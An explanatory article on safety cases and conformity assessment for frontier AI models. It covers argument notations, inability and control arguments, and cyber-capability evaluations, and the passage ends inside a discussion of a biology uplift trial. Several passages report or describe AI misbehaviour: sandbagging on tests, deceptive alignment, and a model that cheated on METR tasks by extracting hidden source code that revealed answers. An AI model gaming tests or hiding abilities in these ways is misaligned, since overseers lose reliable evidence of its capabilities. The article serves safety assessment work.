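# Assurance cases and conformity assessment for frontier AI models

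## What assurance cases and conformity assessment are

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a stated claim about a system holds in a stated setting. Engineers call it a safety case when the claim is that the system is acceptably safe. Conformity assessment is the broader activity of demonstrating that something meets stated requirements, and it ranges from a manufacturer testing its own kettle to an independent inspector issuing a certificate. Operators of nuclear plants, oil platforms and railways have written safety cases for decades. Since 2024, researchers, AI companies and governments have taken up the idea for frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. It is harder to say whether an independent body could certify such a model based on a safety case, and the answer depends on what each of these terms means.

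### The parts of a case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, scope, arguments and evidence. The objective is the top-level claim that the safety case is meant to establish. The scope specifies which version of the system the claim covers, who may use it and how, and for how long. Arguments break the top-level claim into smaller claims and explain why together they imply it. Evidence is the observable facts that support the arguments, such as test results, records and expert judgement.

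Suppose a village wants to reopen a wooden footbridge. The top-level claim is that the bridge is safe enough for up to twenty walkers at a time until next spring. The argument is that walkers could be harmed if the deck broke, the bank gave way or someone fell over the side, and that all of these are very unlikely. The evidence is a load test with sandbags at twice the weight of twenty adults, a surveyor's report on the bank and a measurement of the handrail. A sceptic then asks about ice or a rider on a horse. Each objection is a defeater, a specific reason why part of the case might be wrong, and the village has to answer it or narrow the claim.

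For Buhl and colleagues, a safety case is an argument for an outcome, that the system does not pose unacceptable risk, while a checklist only records what the builder did. They also put the burden of proof on the author, so the reader should assume the system is unsafe until convinced by the argument. The sandbag test alone is not a safety case, and neither is a signed statement that the carpenter followed the county's rules for decks.

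Buhl and colleagues' own sketch of a case for an AI model has the same structure. The model has a trillion parameters, anyone with a free online account can use it, and a second AI system flags suspected misuse to a member of staff. The objective is to keep the yearly probability of the model causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million. The argument is that the model lacks the capability to do such harm even if it tried. The case allows for a year of expected improvement in prompting and in the software around the model, plus some further training. Once progress uses up that allowance, the developer must write a new case. Buhl and colleagues offer this as an illustration and do not claim that such a case would be sound. Their caution is understandable because no test of a model directly measures a one-in-ten-million chance, so the case would depend mostly on the argument.

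### Hazard, risk and what "safe" means

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) give the usual definitions of harm, hazard and risk in *Safety aspects* (2014), known as Guide 51, which they wrote for people who draft standards. Harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Residual risk is the risk that remains once measures to reduce it are in place.

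The guide defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", and tolerable risk as the level people accept in a given context, based on the current values of society. A safe bridge therefore still has some risk, and it can stop being safe without physically changing if attitudes shift or better bridges become cheap. ISO and IEC advise against using "safe" or "safety" as a descriptive adjective because the public tends to read it as a promise of no risk. They recommend "protective helmet" over "safety helmet", for example.

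These definitions fit AI models fairly well, with one exception. Buhl and colleagues count serious disruption of the social and political order as catastrophic, along with deaths and economic damage on a very large scale. Such disruption is not injury or damage to property or the environment, so anyone who wants a safety case to cover it has to broaden the definition of harm and say so. Misuse fits more easily, because Guide 51 requires drafters to consider uses that the supplier never intended but that follow from readily predictable human behaviour. It is readily predictable that someone will ask a public chatbot for help with a cyberattack.

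### The vocabulary of conformity assessment

ISO/IEC 17000, *Conformity assessment* (2020), defines conformity assessment as "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled". A specified requirement is any need or expectation stated in a law, a standard or a contract. The object assessed may be a product, a process, an organisation, a body of data or a claim. Two certificates that mention the same AI company can therefore cover different things, such as a model and the company's management procedures.

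The standard sorts assessors by their relation to the object:

- The first party is whoever provides the object. An outside consultant who acts for the provider and under its control still counts as first party.
- The second party has a user's interest in the object. Customers are the obvious case, but the standard also lists regulators who protect consumers, which may surprise readers who think of a regulator as the model of an independent judge.
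- The third party is independent of the provider and has no user interest.

Under the rule about consultants, an evaluation firm that an AI developer hires and directs is doing first-party work, regardless of whose name is on the report.

The standard also separates activities that everyday speech runs together.

| Term | Meaning in ISO/IEC 17000 | On the footbridge |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Determining a characteristic of the object by a set procedure | Loading the deck with sandbags and measuring the sag |
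| Inspection | Examining the object and judging it against detailed requirements, or against general ones by professional judgement | An engineer looks over the joints for rot |
| Audit | Gathering information and evaluating objectively how far the object meets requirements fixed beforehand | Comparing the maintenance log with the county's upkeep rules |
| Verification | Confirming with objective evidence that a claim is true, as with past events or existing results | Checking that the load test took place and gave the stated figures |
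| Validation | Confirming with objective evidence that a claim is plausible for an intended use | Checking that the bridge can plausibly carry walkers until spring |
| Certification | A third party's formal statement that the object meets the requirements | An independent engineering firm issues a certificate |
| Accreditation | A third party's formal statement that an assessment body is competent, impartial and consistent in a given kind of work | A national body vouches for the engineering firm |

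The distinction between verification and validation is especially important. An assessor can verify a developer's report that a model scored 40 per cent on a test last month. But a claim that the model will not help anyone build a weapon over the coming year is about the future, so on these definitions the assessor can only validate it, which means confirming that it is plausible. The top-level claim of a safety case is nearly always of this second kind.

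Attestation is the issuing of a formal statement that an object meets its requirements. First-party attestation is called declaration, and third-party attestation is called certification. If the object is itself an assessment body, third-party attestation is called accreditation. The statement can be a certificate, a letter or a mark, such as the CE mark on goods sold in Europe. Buyers of certificates tend to overlook ISO/IEC's caution that the statement does not by itself provide any contractual or legal guarantee.

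### From requirement to surveillance

The two vocabularies developed separately, but they describe stages of one process. Someone states a requirement. The developer turns it into a claim about a particular model in a particular setting, gathers evidence and writes the case. A reviewer examines the case, and someone decides whether it succeeds. If it does, a body may issue a statement attesting to the result. Assessment is then repeated to keep that statement valid, which is called surveillance.

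Buhl and colleagues describe a process in which the developer writes the case before a major decision, such as whether to release a model. An internal team or an outside auditor reviews it, and it then goes to the decision-makers, who might be the company's board or a regulator. Sometimes one body both reviews and decides. In the nuclear industry, for example, a regulator must approve the safety case before it licenses a plant. A company working under its own rules could have a designated team write the case, a second team review it and senior management decide. Engineers can also consult the case during development to see which safeguards are still missing, and customers can read it to learn what the developer assumes about them.

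ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2025), a draft guideline on designing assessment schemes, treats the decision as the defining step of the process. The statement of conformity can cover the entire object, even though testing and inspection results apply only to the items tested or inspected. In an assurance case, the argument has to justify extending results from a few thousand test prompts to everything a model might do for millions of users.

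According to the draft, surveillance is necessary where the object can change significantly over time, and a scheme should state how far the object may change before it needs a new assessment. A developer may retrain a model, connect it to new tools or open it to new users within weeks, and outsiders may find a new jailbreak (a way of prompting a model past its safeguards) the day after release. Buhl and colleagues therefore want the case to be updated at fixed intervals or whenever such a change or discovery occurs.

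### Goals and rules

The safety case began in the British nuclear industry in 1965, as a response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) presents it as part of a change from prescriptive to goal-based regulation. Under prescriptive regulation, the authority writes specific rules, for instance about the design of a valve, and checks that the operator has followed them. Under goal-based regulation, the authority sets the goal, and the operator chooses how to meet it and must show that the chosen means are sufficient. The reasoning was that operators know their own plant best and that detailed rules fall behind in a fast-changing industry.

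Safety cases spread to other British industries after major accidents. Offshore oil adopted them after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, the railways after the King's Cross fire of 1987 and the Clapham rail crash of 1988, and the owners of high-rise flats after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017. The Ministry of Defence requires a safety case for the equipment it buys, and makers of self-driving cars write them too. Habli and colleagues favour safety cases, but concede that industries adopted them because they seemed sensible rather than on firm evidence that they work. They also concede that a safety case can become a paperwork exercise, as the review of the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod in 2006 showed.

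Buhl and colleagues compare two ways to regulate frontier AI: setting rules, and setting goals that developers show they have met through safety cases. Rules are public and fairly short, so outsiders can check whether the regulator enforces them evenly, and a company can know in advance whether it complies. But a rule may lock in a poor practice, and it gives companies no reason to invent a better one. Safety cases make the developer, who has most of the expertise, responsible for finding adequate safeguards. They take more resources to write and review, they may be long and partly secret, and the outcome depends on the reviewer's judgement. Buhl and colleagues see risks of gaming and regulatory capture in both approaches, since rules have loopholes and attract lobbying while the regulator drafts them, and a subjective review leaves room for favours.

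They favor safety cases for frontier models because nobody yet knows which rules would work and only a handful of wealthy companies would bear the cost. The first reason looks stronger, since they admit it is unclear whether the number of developers will stay small. They would still let regulators add fixed rules for well-understood risks.

### The proposals for frontier AI

Writers in this field use "frontier model" to mean a highly capable general-purpose model that matches or exceeds the abilities of the most advanced existing ones. A model can therefore stop being a frontier model when more capable ones appear. Most leading developers of frontier models have a safety framework, which is a published policy that sets capability thresholds and the safeguards the company must have in place once a model crosses them. The framework applies to the whole company and all its frontier models, whereas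 a safety case concerns one model in one setting.

Clymer and colleagues and Buhl and colleagues introduced safety cases to frontier AI in two 2024 papers. The idea spread quickly, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) finds it in the safety frameworks of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the International AI Safety Report, and the research programme of the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models.

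In older industries, a safety case accompanies a system from its first design to its retirement, and engineers argue that an aircraft is safe because of the decisions they made while building it. Feakins and colleagues complain that in much of the AI work, the case starts when the model is finished, and the argument is that the model is safe to release because the developer looked for dangerous behaviour and found none. This is a fair description of the work's emphasis, though it applies to some papers more than others. As Feakins and colleagues acknowledge, Buhl and colleagues ask developers to start the case during development and use it to choose safeguards, but most of their paper concerns the decision to deploy.

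### Certifying without agreed requirements

A certificate is a statement that an object meets specified requirements, so someone has to specify them first. ISO/IEC allows a requirement to be as general as "safe to use", so a body could in principle certify a model against that requirement alone. But the ISO/IEC draft also recommends that requirements be unambiguous and specific enough for different assessors to apply them consistently. Two competent bodies applying only "safe to use" could read the same safety case, disagree about how much risk is too much, and reach opposite decisions without either making a mistake.

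Most of the specific requirements for frontier models are still unwritten. In 2024, Buhl and colleagues found no established method for writing assurance cases and no agreement on the standard an adequate case must meet, and they expected the disagreement to grow as models became more capable. They advised developers to start writing cases anyway, because practice will improve the methods, and advised decision-makers not to rely on them yet.

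The village can take the rule of testing the footbridge at twice the expected load from an engineering code. An AI developer that shows its model stays below a threshold in its own safety framework has shown only that it kept to its own policy. Buhl and colleagues insist that the safety case must also justify the framework by explaining why the threshold is set where it is and why a model below it is safe enough to release. A reviewer therefore needs to check that justification as well as the model's compliance.

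One solution is to turn good arguments into fixed standards as experience builds up. Clymer and colleagues suggested something like this, but Feakins and colleagues object that it defeats the purpose of safety cases, which is to avoid rigid rules. The objection seems too strong, because a certifier needs something fixed to certify against. Buhl and colleagues propose a compromise in which regulators use safety cases for the newest models, learn from them which practices work, and write those practices into rules for later models of similar capability. Settled requirements would then always come too late for the models that first needed them, and a certificate for the newest model would have to rest on a standard its own developer had argued for.

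## How a safety claim is broken down into arguments and evidence

If a developer has to argue for its own standard, reviewers need to see the argument in steps small enough to check. The usual method is to start with one broad claim and divide it into narrower ones until a test, a record or an expert's judgement can support each of them.

### From one claim to many

The claim "the model is safe" is too vague for a reviewer to check. A usable top-level claim specifies the model version, deployment, users and period it covers, the harm it addresses, and the maximum acceptable risk of that harm. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) defines the task in roughly this way, requiring the developer to show that the probability of its AI causing a catastrophe during a set "deployment window" stays below a threshold, such as 0.1 per cent. Extending the window requires a new assessment.

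Clymer and colleagues apply the claim to a "macrosystem", which includes the models, the ordinary software around them and the people who review flagged outputs. The developer first turns "no catastrophe" into a list of threat models, or specific ways one could happen. One is that the model's weights, the numbers anyone needs to run a copy of it, leave the company's servers. The developer then justifies its assumptions about the setting, for instance that business customers will obey the terms of service. Next, it splits the macrosystem into smaller subsystems, such as one AI agent plus the filter that checks its output, and argues that each is unlikely to cause a catastrophe alone. Finally, it considers how the subsystems could cause harm together. For example, one agent might find a flaw in a bank's software and another might write the code to exploit it, although neither could do much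 harm by itself.

Evidence supports the narrowest claims. A developer that cannot support a claim should record it as an assumption so that a reviewer can see it and disagree.

The search for defeaters is listed as the last step, but it works better throughout, and a newer method called Assurance 2.0 makes it part of writing the case. Developers are poorly placed to do it alone because they want to release the model. Clymer and colleagues therefore propose that outside experts write a "risk case" arguing that the system is dangerous, so that evaluators hear both sides, as in a trial. Feakins and colleagues object that the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, and that risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases, not accompany them. These objections don't address the concern behind the proposal that reviewers often miss threats the developer left out.

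### Two ways to draw the argument

Most authors draw a safety case as a diagram, using one of two notations. One is Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), named after its three main elements. The argument is the rule for inferring a larger claim from the evidence or from smaller claims.

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, rely mainly on two building blocks for these arguments:

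- Decomposition splits a claim about a whole into claims about its parts. The village in the earlier example does this when it treats the deck, the bank and the handrail of its footbridge separately.
- Substitution replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about something similar. The village does this when it loads the deck with sandbags instead of people.

Each block needs a side-claim to justify it. Decomposition needs a side-claim that the parts cover the whole, and substitution needs one that the two things are alike in the ways that matter. For example, sandbags can weigh as much as people walking across a bridge, but they don't march in step and make the deck sway. In AI safety cases, most of the difficulty lies in these side-claims. It is easy to check that a model failed a test, but much harder to show that the test resembles what a criminal would do with the model.

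Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) divides the same material into six elements.

| GSN element | What it contains | On the footbridge |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A claim that needs support | The bridge is safe enough for up to twenty walkers until spring |
| Strategy | The way a goal divides into smaller goals | Consider each way a walker could come to harm |
| Solution | A reference to evidence | The report of the sandbag test |
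| Context | The setting in which a goal applies | Walkers only, no horses |
| Assumption | A statement the author takes as true without support | The river will not flood before spring |
| Justification | The reason for choosing a goal or strategy | Past accidents on wooden bridges had these causes |

GSN has two kinds of connector. One links a goal to whatever supports it, and the other links an element to its context, assumptions or justifications. Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 that three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in GSN. Clymer and colleagues also use GSN, while Goemans and colleagues chose CAE because newcomers find it easier to read.

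Both notations can express the same argument, and both make gaps easier to spot because a claim with nothing beneath it stands out. Neither shows by itself how strongly one box supports another. Clymer and colleagues allow safety case writers to assign a probability to each box and combine the probabilities. Goemans and colleagues treat every claim as either true or false, and list this among the weaknesses of their template.

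### Four reasons a model might be safe

Clymer and colleagues sort the possible arguments into four types and compare them to four reasons a robber might fail to steal a diamond.

An inability argument claims that the model cannot cause the harm in any realistic setting, even with every restriction removed. To make this argument, a developer needs a red team, a group of people who play the attacker. They list the strategies that a user or the model itself could follow to cause the harm, and design safe "proxy tasks" that stand in for them. The model must fail these tasks even after fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the task done well. The developer must also show that fine-tuning reliably brings out hidden abilities, that the model will stay incapable throughout the deployment window, and that the red team is about as inventive as real attackers. Clymer and colleagues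 expect the last point to be difficult to show, because no red team will think of everything.

A control argument is a kind of safeguards argument because it relies on measures around the model to prevent harm that the model or its users could otherwise cause, as jail keeps a robber from stealing.

A trustworthiness argument claims that the model could cause the harm but reliably behaves as intended. The developer needs tests of the model's behaviour across many situations and a reason to think the behaviour will continue after release. That reason is hard to supply because millions of users may together spend far more effort than the evaluators did on finding a prompt that defeats the model's training. A rare input may also trigger terrible behaviour without appearing in the tests. One proposed solution is to argue that only a model deliberately waiting for an opportunity would cause a catastrophe,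 and then to show that this model is not doing so. Clymer and colleagues think this will probably require fundamental research advances.

In a deference argument, evaluators accept an AI adviser's judgement that another system is safe. They need grounds to believe that the adviser is honest and at least as good a judge as a human expert, so the argument depends on a trustworthiness argument about the adviser. In 2024, Clymer and colleagues considered existing systems far from good enough for this role.

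Clymer and colleagues also rated sixteen specific arguments for practicality, for the most confidence each could give, and for how well it would apply to more powerful models. None got the top rating on all three. Tests of dangerous capabilities, the basis of inability arguments, rated well on practicality and confidence but poorly for more powerful models, because a system that could do half the economically valuable thinking in a large economy would probably have some of those capabilities. They therefore expected developers to rely first on inability, then on control and trustworthiness, and finally on deference.

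### A worked case: cyberattack by an amateur

Goemans and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, then the AI Safety Institute) work through an inability argument in more detail than anyone before them. Their template is for a hypothetical AI system, and a developer would fill in its own model and results.

The top-level claim is that deploying the system poses no unacceptable risk. Goemans and colleagues don't put a number on this, because current methods cannot reliably show that a risk lies below a numerical threshold, and a figure would imply false precision. They also assume that someone else has decided how much risk is acceptable, after weighing the benefits. The claim is then split by type of harm, for example cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control of the AI. A side-claim is that the list includes every major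 type and that the separate risks remain acceptable when added together. The template develops only the cyber branch.

That branch splits into conventional attacks, which use known techniques, and novel attacks, which do not. The two groups cover every attack by definition, but the second contains everything unforeseen, and nobody can test a model on an attack that nobody has imagined. The developer therefore promises to watch for novel attacks after release, revise the case if one appears, and take the system offline quickly if necessary. Goemans and colleagues note that the harm might come faster than the response, and that a company has strong commercial reasons not to withdraw its product.

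For conventional attacks, the developer lists risk models, each consisting of an attacker, a method and a target. In the example, a "technical non-expert" uses the system to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure, such as the power or water supply. This attacker might be a data analyst with little or no knowledge of cybersecurity, and with up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend. The claim is that the system cannot raise this person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice" (someone with one to three years of professional experience) or higher.

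One shortcut is to test only the easiest risk models, on the reasoning that a system that cannot help with a basic attack is unlikely to help with a sophisticated one. This assumes that tasks that are hard for people are also hard for models, which is often false. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly, but easily completes others that people find hard. A developer that relies on the shortcut should therefore also test at least a few of the harder risk models.

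The template next sets proxy tasks, since letting a model attack a real power station would be dangerous. The tasks are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. They are easy to mark because the player either finds the text or doesn't. One set of challenges tests finding flaws and another tests exploiting them. To set the pass mark, evaluators measure or estimate how well non-experts and apprentices do with only an internet search to help them. The system must stay below the apprentice level on both sets. Even a good experiment is limited by the fact that paid volunteers are less determined than criminals.

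The developer can then test the system by having people use it through a chat window and measuring how much they improve, or by letting the model work alone as an agent. Goemans and colleagues see a need for both, because a skilled attacker could build an agent that is more capable than the attacker chatting with the model. The claim at the bottom of the diagram is one that a test can settle directly, such as that the system scored no higher than the apprentice level at finding flaws.

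A model may score low on a test despite having the ability, either because the evaluators didn't try hard enough to draw it out or because the model deliberately did badly, which researchers call sandbagging. To show that the evaluators tried hard enough, the developer presents evidence that it kept improving the prompts, tools and fine-tuning until further effort brought little gain. It also gives independent reviewers a record of the process. To argue against sandbagging, it points to the fine-tuning results, since training on successful examples should make it harder for a model to hide an ability. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought current models were very unlikely to sandbag. They assumed, without giving evidence, that inability, too little effort and sandbagging are the only possible explanations for a low score.

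Two of the template's defeaters illustrate how a developer might respond to an objection:

- Evaluators under pressure to release may choose tasks that the model happens to be bad at. The developer can have outsiders validate the choice of tasks, or follow a published task standard.
- A government may hold a private database of software flaws and train the model on it, getting results the evaluators never saw. The developer can set the threshold low enough for the model to stay harmless even after such an improvement.

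Clymer and colleagues call the extra room in the second response a margin of safety, and suggest measuring it by testing the model on easier versions of the dangerous task. The drawback is that the wider the required margin, the sooner a new model will be too capable to meet it.

### When the model passes the test

By the spring of 2026, the strongest models were well beyond the apprentice level. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

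AISI also built a practice network, or "range", because capture-the-flag tasks test skills in isolation and a real attack combines them. The range simulates a 32-step attack on a company, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that the attack would take people 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps across all ten. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

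In May, AISI reported that a later checkpoint (saved version) of the same model completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10. The newer checkpoint also completed a second range in 3 of 10 attempts, where the April version had never succeeded. Ten attempts are too few to establish that the success rate doubled between the two versions, but the result on the second range makes it hard to dismiss the improvement as luck. A top-level claim that named only "Claude Mythos Preview" would have covered both versions, so the claim has to specify the exact version.

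AISI cautions that the ranges have no defenders, that the model is not penalised for setting off alarms, and that it starts with access to the network, so AISI cannot say whether Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended system. These limits matter for predicting real attacks, but the developer still cannot rely on an inability argument. Failing such an easy test would have been good evidence of inability. Once a model passes it, the developer has to argue that other people's defences will stop the attack, and most of the evidence for that is outside the developer's control.

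OpenAI reached the same point that summer with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), posted on 7 August, said the company could not rule out that Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities under its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. Since a developer making a safety case has the burden of proof, that admission was already enough to defeat an inability argument at that threshold. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that Astra did meet the threshold, the first of the company's models to do so. This means that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The conclusion is OpenAI's own judgement under its own definition, but a company has little reason to exaggerate a capability when doing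 so obliges it to add safeguards before release.

A safety case for Astra therefore has to rest on safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI designed the additional safety work to guard against malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model. OpenAI warned that the safeguards may mistake legitimate work for misuse. A ChatGPT user might then have to review the flagged action, while a task running through OpenAI's API would stop. The developer needs evidence about how often the safeguards miss an attack and how well they withstand attempts to get around them, as in a 2025 example case for safeguards against misuse. The cyber template provides little of this evidence because it assumes throughout that the model has no safeguards and is still harmless.

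Inability arguments remain useful for smaller models and for harms that a model is far from being able to cause. A developer could also use an inability argument for one risk, such as making weapons, and rely on safeguards for another, such as cyberattacks, in the same case.

### The safety engineers' criticism

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, have two main criticisms of these cases. One is that the diagram in the cyber template doesn't explain why the evidence supports the claim, which they say is the purpose of the notation. The diagram places three pieces of evidence directly beneath the claim that the system poses no unacceptable risk of novel attacks, with no argument in between.

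They are right about this claim, though the rule needs care because evidence must eventually attach to some claim, and in their own GSN diagram it attaches directly to the lowest goals. The claim about novel attacks is far too broad to be a lowest claim. Goemans and colleagues say that authors must refine a claim until evidence can substantiate it, but here they stopped too soon. The missing argument would be roughly that the developer will notice any new kind of attack, work out what it means for the case, and withdraw the system before serious harm occurs. This is not an inability argument, because it depends on the company being quick and willing to act. The two weaknesses that Goemans and colleagues list would then be objections to specific steps in the argument.

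The other complaint, already mentioned, is that the AI work neglects how developers build their models. Feakins and colleagues point out that aerospace engineers test engines against bird strikes, but that the test is one step in a much longer argument. They propose that the developer start a risk assessment at the first design and continue it until the model is retired. The developer would identify the hazards, remove those it can, reduce the others and record what remains.

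One example concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model contains information about these weapons because its training data mentions them, and the data is too large to clean completely. The developer therefore trains the model on human ratings of its answers, which makes harmful answers less likely. Because this method is imperfect, the developer also trains the model to reason about safety rules before answering. Someone in charge must then decide whether to accept side effects, such as a model that flatters users more.

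Feakins and colleagues also sketch a safety case in GSN. The top goal is that the system does not lead to catastrophic impact. Two hazardous events sit beneath it: the weapons risk and "deceptive alignment", in which a model behaves well under observation while pursuing other aims. For each event, the argument covers controls during development, during deployment and after release, with evidence for each stage. The sketch covers much more of a model's life than the cyber template, but in far less depth. Its evidence comes from published research on various systems, so it shows how a case could be structured but does not support a claim about any particular model.

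Goemans and colleagues offered their template as a proof of concept, not a complete case, and limited it to one type of harm and one decision. AISI likewise said that a full case would include arguments about the organisation, for instance that it has a good safety culture and properly trained staff.

Testing also matters more for AI than for engines. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that developers discover a model's capabilities after training instead of specifying them beforehand. An engineer can explain from the drawings why a turbine blade should survive a bird strike, whereas a developer can't tell from the training plan which cyberattacks the finished model will be able to carry out. Good decisions during development can make harm less likely, but the developer still has to test whether they worked.

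The criticism of scope has more force now than it would have had against a weak model, because how carefully a company built a model matters little if the model cannot cause a given harm. When a model can cause the harm and only safeguards prevent it, a reviewer will want to know what the developer removed from the training data, when it began planning the safeguards, and who had the authority to delay the release.

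### Broader arguments and reusable parts

The BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument from Habli and colleagues addresses the whole system and its place in society. A balanced case covers safety alongside other ethical concerns, such as privacy and fairness, and the trade-offs between them. An integrated case connects the technical, social and ethical parts so that a reader can trace one to another. A grounded case follows established safety practice, including attention to context and effort in proportion to the risk. The approach is intended for both narrow AI systems and frontier models.

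The main difference from the cyber template is that Habli and colleagues want the safety case to weigh benefits against harms, whereas Goemans and colleagues leave that decision to someone outside the case. Including it better reflects what "acceptable" involves, since people accept risks for the sake of benefits. It also makes certification harder, because an assessor who is competent to judge a cyber test has no special authority on how much privacy a society should give up for a useful model. The two approaches can be combined by making a detailed inability or safeguards argument one branch of a BIG argument.

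Lee and colleagues, at the Australian research agency CSIRO and the University of Ottawa, classify claims into three types, arguments into five and evidence into seven. The types overlap, and the inability claim in the cyber template would count as a capability-based claim. They distinguish a template, which lays out the structure of a case for a given setting, from a pattern, a smaller piece of reasoning that authors can reuse in many cases. Their four patterns cover capabilities that testing uncovers, comparison with an existing system, models that change after release, and decisions that depend on a risk threshold. Their example is a government system that evaluates tenders, which is very different from a frontier model that can attack a network.

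The comparison pattern is useful where nobody can define the right answer. A developer argues that its system is no worse than the people or software it replaces, so it does not have to say how safe is safe enough. But as Lee and colleagues acknowledge, often nobody formally certified the older system either. A developer could then show convincingly that its model does no worse than the current process without giving a certifier any reason to think that process is acceptable.

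## What evaluations and other evidence can show about a model

Every branch of a safety case has to end in something the developer observed. The observation never fully establishes the claim it supports, so the reviewer also has to accept an inference from one to the other, and that inference depends on the kind of evidence.

| Evidence | Claim it can support | What the reviewer must also accept |
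|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | The model cannot do a dangerous task | The evaluators drew out its full ability, and the test resembles the real task |
| Human uplift trials | The model adds little to what people can already do | The participants, their time and the model resemble those in a real attack |
| Safeguard tests | Attackers rarely get past the protections | Real attackers are no more inventive or persistent than the testers |
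| Alignment tests | The model refrains from harm it could cause | It behaves the same way when nobody is testing it |
| Written reasoning and internals | No hidden aim lies behind the good behaviour | The text or internal signal reflects what drives the behaviour |
| Incident and usage records | Harm in actual use is rare | Someone would have noticed the harm, and future use will resemble past use |

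Ability and propensity need separate evidence because, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, success at a task reveals little about when a system will attempt it. An argument that a model is unable to cause harm therefore needs capability tests, while an argument that it can be trusted not to cause harm needs alignment tests.

Both need construct validity, meaning that a test measures what its users think it measures. Nobody can measure a model's mathematical reasoning directly, the way they can measure a person's height. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two checks from the social sciences. Scores on several mathematics tests should rise and fall together (convergent validity), and the pattern of scores should distinguish mathematics from other abilities (discriminant validity). These checks are harder to run for an ability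 such as helping an amateur attack a power station, because few tests of it exist. In the safety-case notation described earlier, construct validity is the side-claim that lets a developer substitute a test of an ability for the ability itself.

### Capability tests

A success on a capability test is stronger evidence than a failure, because a model may fail only because it was prompted poorly, which evaluators call under-elicitation. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured under-elicitation for one ability, telling test conversations from real ones. Questions that worked well on one model understated the ability of others by up to 0.08, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Its remedy is to choose the best questions for each model using a fifth of the data, then check the choice on the rest.

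Some test items are wrong. Li and colleagues dropped a question inherited from earlier work because it assumed every real user is human and so mislabelled real traffic from automated systems. Evaluators can also make mistakes when running a test. According to the change log of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company revised Astra's scores on a health benchmark 19 days after publication because it had misconfigured the evaluation. The usual remedies are to audit the items, publish corrections and follow a common standard for building tests. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles from leading conferences, offers a checklist for building them.

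Even a sound test item can give a misleading score if the model finds a way around it. METR (2026), a non-profit evaluator, had this problem in June when it tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) notes that time horizon is not how long the model can keep running. METR says a model cheats when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies that the task forbids. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

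The result depends on how METR scores those attempts:

- If they count as failures, which is METR's standard method, the time horizon is about 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent interval of 5 to 40 hours.
- If METR discards them, it is 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.
- If they count as successes, it is more than 270 hours, well beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks.

Evaluators can count an attempt in which the model cheated as a failure, count it as a success, or discard it, and none of these choices is clearly right. The model might also have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure may understate its ability. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for a different skill. Discarding such attempts leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most, which is why the interval extends beyond five years of full-time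 work.

METR considers none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, but based that conclusion on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion may well be correct, but in a safety case it would depend on the developer's own scores and on this model following the trend, and its author should say so.

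### A laboratory trial with beginners

An uplift trial measures how much a model helps people, compared with the tools they already have. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the largest public trial of this kind in a physical biology laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone.

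Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions and attempt five tasks modelled on the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked alone, without protocols or technical training. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them. The models ran without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests.

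The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four people in the AI group did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five in the internet group (6.6 per cent). The difference was not statistically significant, but a developer could not conclude from this that the models gave no uplift.

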